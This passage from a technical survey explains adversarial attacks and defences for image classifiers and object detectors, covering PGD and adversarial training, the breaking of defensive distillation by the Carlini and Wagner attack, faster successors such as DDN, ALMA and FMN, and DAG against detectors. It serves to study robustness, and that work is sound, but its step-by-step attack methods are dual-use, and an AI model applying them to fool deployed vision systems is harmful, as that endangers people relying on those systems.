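| Basic iterative | ordinary | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative | adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on images altered by the one-step attack almost to the level for unaltered images, and it lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. It gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples was slow, lowered ordinary accuracy and produced no robustness. Kurakin and colleagues thought much larger networks might be necessary. In their tests, an adversarially trained Inception-v3 became steadily more robust as they widened it, up to twice its normal width.

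Tramèr and colleagues examined the same kind of network a few months later and found gradient masking. Training had lowered the cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations from 0.13 to 0.02. The loss had become sharply curved close to each image. It had not become flat, since the gradient was on average longer than before.

A small change to the attack raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. The modified attack first moves the image in a random direction by half the perturbation budget, then computes the gradient there and uses the other half to step along it. Two gradient steps, each of half the budget, produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient.

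### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) added a random start to the iterative attack. They called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD), after a standard method for optimising within limits. The method takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the nearest allowed point. With an L-infinity budget, projection clips each pixel value. With an L2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ to that length.

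PGD and iterative FGSM therefore have the same update rule, and Mądry and colleagues describe the earlier method as essentially PGD. In practice, PGD starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image, and the attacker can run it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. PGD also usually allows more total movement, because a pixel value that starts at one edge of its budget must move $2\epsilon$ to reach the other. Kurakin and colleagues' rule allows at most $1.25\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and tested with 20 steps of size 2, which allows a total movement of 40.

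PGD may not find the worst perturbation, because a network's loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to see how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but the loss at these peaks was very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks, so a network that resists PGD should resist every such attack.

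The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. All the runs used the same loss and update rule, so they could all miss the same peak, and the researchers acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Restarts also lowered the final accuracy somewhat, from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20, in 40-step attacks on their robust MNIST network.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, it is

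$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x + r,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no attack within the budget can cause a large loss on it. Training on FGSM examples fits the same formula but approximates the inner maximum in one step.

To train, one needs the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. That looks difficult, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. A result called Danskin's theorem removes the difficulty. If $r^*$ is the only worst perturbation, then

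$$\nabla_\theta \max_r J(\theta, x + r, y) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x + r^*, y)$$

Each iteration finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. The theorem justifies this procedure only loosely, because it requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, while ReLU networks do not have a smooth loss and PGD finds only a local maximum. The steady fall in adversarial loss during training is stronger support for the procedure.

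### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a wide ResNet in three ways with a budget of 8 out of 255. The PGD attack used in training took seven steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

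The network trained on FGSM examples showed label leaking under FGSM. Adding a small random step before FGSM, as Tramèr and colleagues had done, barely affected the network, and its accuracy was still 95.0%. But it had no robustness under PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps.

PGD training made the network more robust but reduced its accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Network size also affected the results. A ResNet one-tenth as wide reached 79.4% on unaltered images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every image the same label.

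The larger MNIST network did much better. With a budget of 0.3, it classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starts. An ordinary network of the same design scored 6.4% under FGSM alone. But MNIST is easier to defend because its pixels are nearly all black or white. A change of 0.3 moves a black pixel to at most 0.3 and a white one to no less than 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 removes the perturbation.

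The robust network had learned something close to this. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each of which applied a threshold to single pixels. Tramèr and colleagues report that rounding pixels to black or white makes a network about as robust without adversarial training. But when Mądry and colleagues built the learned features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image. Such a threshold does not work on photographs, so the CIFAR-10 figures are a better guide to what PGD training can do.

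### The cost of many steps

Each training step with $N$-step PGD needs $N$ extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly $N$ times as long. This slowed the use of PGD training on ImageNet, but *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes training there with 30 PGD steps on 128 graphics cards, which took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152.

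In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter tested whether a one-step attack could be enough for adversarial training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples at a budget of 8/255 and evaluated them with 50-step PGD from ten starting points. Robust accuracy was 0% when FGSM started from the original image, but 46.1% after 12 minutes of training when it started from a random point and took a step slightly larger than the budget. Seven-step PGD training with the same general speed-ups reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the original version by Mądry and colleagues had taken more than three days.

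Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start works because, followed by clipping, it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the gradient is more reliable over short distances. It had seemed to work by making the training examples more varied. When they dropped the randomness and shortened the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, robust accuracy was 45.4%, against 45.6% with a random start. They also changed every pixel of each PGD training example by the maximum amount allowed, which removed most of the variety but left robust accuracy at about 50.5%.

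One-step adversarial training failed at larger perturbation sizes. With a random start, its robust accuracy fell to zero at 10/255. At 16/255, stopping training before robust accuracy collapsed gave 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. Over longer distances, the gradient changes direction too much for one step to find the worst perturbations, so the network does not learn to resist them.

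### How researchers use PGD in 2025 and 2026

PGD is now a common default for both attacks and training, usually with a fixed number of steps that papers write after the name. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes ten steps, or PGD-10, as the standard for evaluation. According to *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), training on MNIST still usually uses 40 steps. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) cut the number of PGD steps in training from ten to three to save computation.

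Restarts seem to affect an attack's measured success rate more than they affect how models rank against each other. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* compared rankings of 20 networks using one start and five, and found a rank correlation above 0.97. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts raised the attack's success rate on vision transformers without changing which models were more vulnerable. Neither result rules out gradient masking, since a defence that makes PGD fail from one start may make it fail from all of them. PGD's fixed step size is another weakness, and later test suites set the step size automatically.

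Inception-v3 is also still in use. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) trained it to recognise faces, with and without ten-step PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). PGD training lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images from 96.9% to 93.3% for one face dataset and from 91.2% to 83.4% for another.

Robustness from PGD training also tends not to extend far beyond the budget used in training. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and tested them with 20 attack steps from three random starts. A network trained at a budget of 0.1 had 73.0% robust accuracy at that budget but only 8.4% at 0.2, compared with 68.2% at 0.2 for a network trained at that larger budget.

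Durgule also recorded how the gradient's direction changed during the attack. After the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2, although the second was far more robust at the larger budget. Sharp changes in the gradient's direction make FGSM unreliable, but they don't show whether a network is robust. Testing robustness requires an iterative attack, which recomputes the gradient at each step.

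## 2016 to 2017: The Carlini and Wagner attack

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that a new defence, defensive distillation, cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. The defence had made the gradient vanish, but the adversarial examples still existed. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that found them for every image they tried.

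### Defensive distillation

The defence depends on a constant $T$, the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1 and turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 100, the same logits give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. A high temperature therefore brings the probabilities closer together but keeps the classes in the same order.

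Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train the second network on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
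4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to pick a few pixels and then changes each by a large amount. The attack could change at most 112 values, and they ran it on 100 images with nine targets each. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell to 0.45% on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

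Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation makes the network smoother. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, and they expected the weights to preserve this when the temperature returned to 1. As evidence, they reported an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

A network trained at a temperature of 100 can learn logits 100 times larger and so produce the same probabilities as one trained at a temperature of 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one.

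At a temperature of 1, softmax does not scale down these large logits. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 give the second class a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ and the third about $10^{-87}$, the latter of which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The slope of a probability with respect to its own logit is $p_i(1 - p_i)$, so it approaches zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. An attack that differentiates the probabilities therefore gets almost no gradient, however close the decision boundary is, an effect called gradient masking.

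In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted FGSM. The same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner broke it on MNIST by dividing the logits by $T$ before softmax, which restored the gradient. With this and two smaller changes, JSMA reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. However, they had tuned the attack for the distilled network.

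Dividing the logits did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. For their main attack, they changed the loss function.

### The L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner started from the penalty problem of 2013, but squared the norm and put the constant $c$ on the loss:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2^2 + c\, f(x + r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

For a target class $t$, their loss is

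$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this loss is the difference between the highest logit and the target's logit, so it reaches zero once the target's logit matches the highest. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, the loss is 2. With a larger $\kappa$, the loss keeps decreasing until the target's logit exceeds all others by $\kappa$, which produces more confident mistakes.

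The Carlini and Wagner attack computes its loss from the logits, so softmax cannot flatten it. Defensive distillation makes the loss roughly 100 times larger, but dividing its weight $c$ by 100 gives the same optimization problem as before.

The two-pixel classifier $g(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ shows how $c$ works. At (0.8, 0.2), the score is 1.6 and the label is A. To reach B, the attacker minimises $\|r\|_2^2 + c \max(g(x + r), 0)$:

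| $c$ | Length of $r$ | New score $g$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.975 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | A |
| 0.128 | 0.32 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0 | B |

When $c$ is below 0.128, shortening the perturbation reduces the objective more than lowering the loss further would, so the attack stops short of the boundary. At 0.128 it reaches the boundary, and a larger $c$ does not lengthen the perturbation because the loss is already zero. Cross-entropy keeps falling beyond the boundary, which is why the 2013 version of this example produced perturbations as long as 0.759.

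In a deep network, a large $c$ can lead to a poor solution because gradient descent starts by reducing the loss as quickly as possible, regardless of the perturbation's length. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but the perturbations were longer. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best over all values of $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

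Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Instead of changing a pixel directly, the attack changes a new variable $w_i$ and sets

$$x_i + r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every $w_i$ gives a valid pixel. A pixel of 0.8 corresponds to $w_i = 0.69$. Adding 1 to $w_i$ raises the pixel to 0.97, and adding another 1 raises it only to 0.995.

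The attack minimises the whole expression with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable from recent gradients. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, gave equally good results but took longer. To avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, the attack can also start from several random points that are no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

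An image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attack must round its result. Earlier attacks could mostly ignore rounding because their changes were large. On Inception-v3, the attack's average perturbation had an L2 length of 0.32 for the easiest target. Spread evenly over the image's 268,203 values, that would be less than a sixth of a brightness step each, and rounding would erase it. If rounding stops an adversarial example from working, the attack searches for a fix by changing one pixel value at a time. Carlini and Wagner report that this search never failed.

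### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit loss after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST attacks. Each attack tried 20 values of $c$, with 10,000 steps of Adam per value. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations found with the tanh substitution, with the success rate in brackets. In the first column, "margin" means how far the target class scores below the highest-scoring other class, and softplus is a smooth version of $\max(0, x)$.

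| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Probability margin, cut off at zero | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Probability margin, softplus | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $0.5 - p_t$, cut off at zero | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| $-\log(2p_t - 2)$ | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
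| Logit margin, cut off at zero | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Logit margin, softplus | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The fifth formula must contain a misprint, since $2p_t - 2$ is never positive and so has no logarithm.

In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy is the worst of the four losses that always succeeded, although they call it the worst of all seven. Its perturbations were 25% to 29% longer than those of the best loss. The other three losses failed on more than four in ten random targets, and their average perturbations look short only because the averages leave out the failures.

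The failures occur because those three losses depend directly on probabilities, which hardly change near the original image and then change quickly close to the boundary. A value of $c$ large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later on. For the loss based on $0.5 - p_t$, the average value of $c$ that worked was about a million.

Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it is harder to accept there because the slope of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $-(1 - p_t)$, which is steepest when the target is unlikely. The explanation would fit the cross-entropy of the correct label, whose slope is almost zero when the network is confident. Another problem with cross-entropy, which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) describe in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, is that it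 has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the term for the perturbation's length.

The method for keeping pixels valid mattered less. With the chosen loss and random targets, the average perturbation length was 3.47 with a tanh change of variables and 3.41 when the attack clipped the pixels after each step. Clipping inside the loss gave 4.11, because a pixel far past its limit no longer has a gradient to bring it back.

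### The L0 and L-infinity attacks

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack repeatedly. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the change in that pixel by the gradient of the loss there. The pixel that contributed least goes back to its original value and stays fixed. The L0 attack repeats these steps until the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels.

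In the toy example, the L2 perturbation is (−0.192, 0.256) and the gradient of the score is (3, −4). The first pixel's change lowers the score by 0.576 and the second's by 1.024, so the attack holds the first pixel at its original value. It then succeeds by raising only the second pixel, by 0.4, for an L0 size of 1. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, holding the pixel with the smallest change instead, ignoring the gradient, produced L0 sizes about 1.5 times as large.

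The L-infinity norm has a different problem, because its gradient involves only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, gradient descent reduces the first and may let the second grow past it, then does the reverse. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_r \; c\, f(x + r) + \sum_i \max(|r_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever every change is below it, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Going from 1 to 0.006 takes about 49 rounds. Both attacks start with a very small $c$ and double it until they succeed.

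### Results on Inception-v3

Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. For their own attacks, the untargeted column gives the result closest to the original photograph over 100 sampled targets, and the last column gives the result for the hardest of those targets. For FGSM and iterative FGSM, they searched for the smallest perturbation limit that worked on each image. The averages cover only successful attacks.

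| Attack | Norm | Untargeted | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 | 48 (100%) | 410 (100%) | 5,200 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 (100%) | – | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
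| Iterative FGSM | L-infinity | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack was the first published L0 attack to produce chosen labels on ImageNet. For a random target label, it changed 410 of the image's 89,401 pixels, or about 0.5%. JSMA could not run on images this large because searching over pairs of pixels would take about $2^{36}$ operations per step.

In the L-infinity results, targeted attacks were much harder for the one-step method, FGSM, which reached a random target on only 2% of images. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 99%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack improved on it mainly by needing smaller changes. In the untargeted column, all three methods average a change of 0.004, which is one brightness step and the smallest valid change to an image file, so the column can't be used to rank them.

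The table only partly supports Carlini and Wagner's further claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can give an image any desired label. The average change of 0.006 is about 1.5 brightness steps, and the 0.01 for the hardest targets is about 2.5. Even a one-step change doesn't always flip only the lowest bit, since going from 3 to 4 changes three bits. The averages support the claim for some label on a typical image, but not for any label on every image.

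Contrary to what Carlini and Wagner state, their attacks did not find the closest adversarial example in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, the average L-infinity distance was 0.0078 for iterative FGSM and 0.0092 for their attack.

The attack's advantage over DeepFool in L2 is also uncertain. When Rony and colleagues ran both attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 other ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's average L2 distance was 0.38 and Carlini and Wagner's was 0.47, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. The two comparisons used different code for both attacks. Rony and colleagues also ran a single untargeted attack per image instead of taking the best of 100 targets, which probably explains part of the difference. DeepFool did much worse on adversarially trained networks, averaging 4.96 on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 2.08 for Carlini and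 Wagner's attack.

### Breaking distillation

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at a temperature of 100, the setting that had seemed hardest to attack. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image. The table compares average perturbation sizes for random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
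| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation increased the L2 and L-infinity distances between the original images and the adversarial examples by about 80%. The distilled network was still easy to fool, since the L-infinity distance was only 0.023, or about six brightness steps on a 0 to 255 scale.

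Papernot and colleagues had found that attacks on MNIST failed more often as the temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner repeated this test with temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA again failed more often at higher temperatures, but the average distance found by the L2 attack was barely correlated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had therefore weakened JSMA without moving the decision boundary further away.

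Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using its gradients, by transferring examples from an ordinary network. An example that only just crosses the boundary of one network may not cross the boundary of another, so they increased $\kappa$ to produce examples that the original network misclassified with higher confidence. They first tested this on two ordinary MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the training data. The transfer rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was a distilled one, transfer reached 100% at $\kappa = 40$.

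A larger $\kappa$ generally requires a larger perturbation, which may account for part of the increase in transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had also seen transfer increase when they enlarged their perturbations. Testing whether high-confidence examples transfer is still a useful check on a defence that hides its gradients. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence show that these examples fail to transfer to it, and also attack it directly with a strong method.

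*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant. It identifies gradient masking and transfer as relevant to the failure. Attackers also broke many later defences with attacks tailored to them.

### The cost of the attack and its faster successors

Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity methods, though none took more than a few minutes per image. The running time matters little when attacking one image, but it is a serious obstacle to testing thousands of images or to adversarial training.

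Most of the attack's computation goes into searching for $c$. Rony and colleagues found that the best value on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ between images, a factor of about 65,000. The attack therefore has to search for $c$ on each image, solving the whole problem again for each value it tries.

Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no such constant. At each step, it moves a set distance along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. DDN reduces this length by 5% if the current image fools the network and increases it by 5% otherwise. The perturbation moves back and forth across the decision boundary while its direction improves. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images with Inception-v3.

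| Attack | Average L2 | Success | Gradients per image | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search for $c$ | 0.47 | 100% | 21,309 | 35.5 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner, one $c$, up to 100 steps | 0.99 | 100% | 48 | 4.8 minutes |
| DDN, 100 steps | 0.38 | 99.6% | 100 | 9.9 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.36 | 100% | 1,000 | 99 minutes |

DDN's advantage was largest on difficult targets. With 1,000 steps, its perturbations for the hardest of 100 targets averaged 1.22 in length, compared with the 2.22 that Carlini and Wagner had reported. On MNIST, however, the full Carlini and Wagner attack found slightly shorter untargeted perturbations, at 1.40 compared with DDN's 1.42.

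ALMA, introduced in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), also avoids the repeated search for $c$. At every step, it raises the weight on misclassification if the network still gives the right label and lowers it if the label is wrong. A running average prevents sudden jumps in the weight. ALMA also divides the gap between the logits by the difference between the highest and third-highest logit, so the scale of the logits has no effect.

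On three ImageNet ResNet-50s, two of them adversarially trained, ALMA's typical L2 distance was 0.38 with 100 gradients and 0.35 with 1,000. The Carlini and Wagner attack reached 0.57 with about 7,200 gradients, and using over 67,000 did not reduce the distance.

Carlini and Wagner's attack showed a more serious weakness on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, where it succeeded on only 2.6% of images, even with ten times as many steps. ALMA succeeded on all of them, with a median distance of 1.26, and DDN on 99.3%, with a median of 0.97. A researcher who used only Carlini and Wagner's attack would have thought the network almost impossible to fool.

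DDN works only with the L2 norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L-infinity. Its attack, FMN, treats the chosen length as a maximum, while DDN forces the perturbation to have exactly that length. Until FMN first fools the network, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the logit gap and its gradient, much as DeepFool does.

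FMN often came within 10% of its final distance in 10 to 30 steps. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, it needed 94 steps and reached a median L2 distance of 1.23, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 799 and reached 4.22. The distances were much closer on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network, at 0.61 for FMN and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These figures come from choosing the best settings for each image separately, which favours attacks that are sensitive to their settings. *HO-FMN* (2024) lets researchers choose FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule separately.

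When Cinà and colleagues compared attack implementations, DDN, ALMA and FMN all came close to the smallest known L2 perturbations using about 1,000 gradients per image. Scores also depended on the code library. On one model, FMN's original code scored 96.4 out of 100, while the Foolbox version scored 48.

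## 2017 to 2026: Attacks on object detection

An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, but an object detector picks its labelled boxes from hundreds or thousands of candidates. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended gradient attacks to detectors by summing the loss over many candidates. Attacks on image files soon worked almost every time, but researchers disagreed for longer about whether a physical object, such as an altered road sign, could fool a detector.

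### How a detector works

YOLO v2, short for "you only look once", is a convolutional detector that several of these attacks target. As Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, describe it, the network divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. Each box comes with 85 numbers:

- four coordinates, for the box's centre, width and height
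- an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object at all
- 80 class probabilities

SSD, which also predicts all its boxes in a single pass, has no objectness score and instead treats "background" as one more class. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network picks out boxes that probably contain something, and a classifier then labels each one.

Most of the candidates are empty or duplicates. YOLO v2 drops every box whose objectness score times its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score, discarding any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeating this with the highest-scoring remaining box. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two 10 by 10 boxes, one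 shifted sideways by 2, share an area of 80 and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

Researchers evaluate detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object enough, often with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, but tends to lower precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

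Suppose the test images contain two dogs and the detector predicts three dog boxes, with scores of 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong) and 0.6 (correct). Precision is 1 when the detector has found one dog and 2/3 when it has found both, so the average precision is 0.83. If an attack removes the box with the 0.6 score, the average precision falls to 0.5.

### The sum over boxes and where independence fails

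Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write out the training loss of YOLOv3, a later version of YOLO. With slightly simplified notation, it is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \Big[ m_i\, \ell(1, C_i) + \lambda_1 (1 - m_i)\, \ell(0, C_i) + \lambda_2\, m_i\, \ell_{\text{loc}}(b_i) + m_i\, \ell_{\text{class}}(p_i) \Big]$$

Here $S$ is the number of candidate boxes, and $m_i$ is 1 if box $i$ is responsible for a real object and 0 otherwise. The first two terms push the objectness score $C_i$ towards 1 for responsible boxes and towards 0 for all others. The last two penalise errors in the coordinates $b_i$ and class probabilities $p_i$. Each box has its own terms, so the outputs are independent in the same sense as for classifiers and segmentation networks.

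The independence is incomplete, because each object must be assigned to a box. YOLOv3 assigns each object by its position and its overlap with preset box shapes called anchors. This assignment does not depend on the network's predictions, so an attacker can treat every $m_i$ as a constant. DETR-type (Detection Transformer) detectors instead choose the matching between objects and predictions that fits best overall, so changing one prediction can reassign the others.

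In Faster R-CNN, the proposed boxes depend on the image. A perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel every current box may also cause the network to propose new ones, which the classifier can still label correctly.

Non-maximum suppression also makes the detector's outputs depend on one another. If three overlapping boxes on one dog have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the detector reports only the first. If an attack lowers that box's score to 0.1, the detector reports the 0.8 box instead and still finds the dog. Suppression is also a discrete step with no useful gradient, so attackers usually leave it out of the loss and try to change every candidate that could replace the reported box.

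### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie and colleagues called their method Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It treats each proposal as a target $t_n$ with a correct label $l_n$, and gives it a wrong label $l'_n$. They chose the wrong labels by shuffling the list of classes once per image, so that all the dogs in a picture might become trains. With $z_c(x, t_n)$ for the logit of class $c$ at target $t_n$, the attack lowers the sum

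$$L(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[ z_{l_n}(x, t_n) - z_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \big]$$

At each step, only the targets that the network still classifies correctly count. If $A_m$ is the set of these active targets at step $m$, the attack computes

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in A_m} \big[ \nabla_x z_{l'_n}(x_m, t_n) - \nabla_x z_{l_n}(x_m, t_n) \big]$$

and rescales the result before adding it to the image:

$$x_{m+1} = x_m + \frac{0.5}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m$$

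The pixel value that changes most therefore moves by half a brightness step, and the others move in proportion to their gradients, whereas iterative FGSM would move them all equally. The attack ends when no active targets remain or after 150 steps, and the final perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Dropping a target once the network gets it wrong has much the same purpose as the cut-off in Carlini and Wagner's loss. Otherwise, the attack could keep lowering the summed loss by pushing targets that are already wrong further, while leaving others untouched.

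DAG sets no explicit limit on the size of its perturbations. It keeps them small by taking small steps and stopping early, so it doesn't exactly match either of the two standard problem statements.

Xie and colleagues attacked far more boxes than the detector normally uses, because new proposals can appear on the altered image. They raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression in the region proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They kept the boxes that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for its class. Any new box was then likely to lie within a few pixels of one already attacked. The attack became stronger as the number of proposals grew.

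The researchers tested detection on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. The same algorithm can attack segmentation networks by treating each pixel as a target, with up to 200 steps. Segmentation is scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the IoU for the pixels of each class, averaged over the classes. The last column shows the score after the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation.

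| Network | Score | Original images | Under DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
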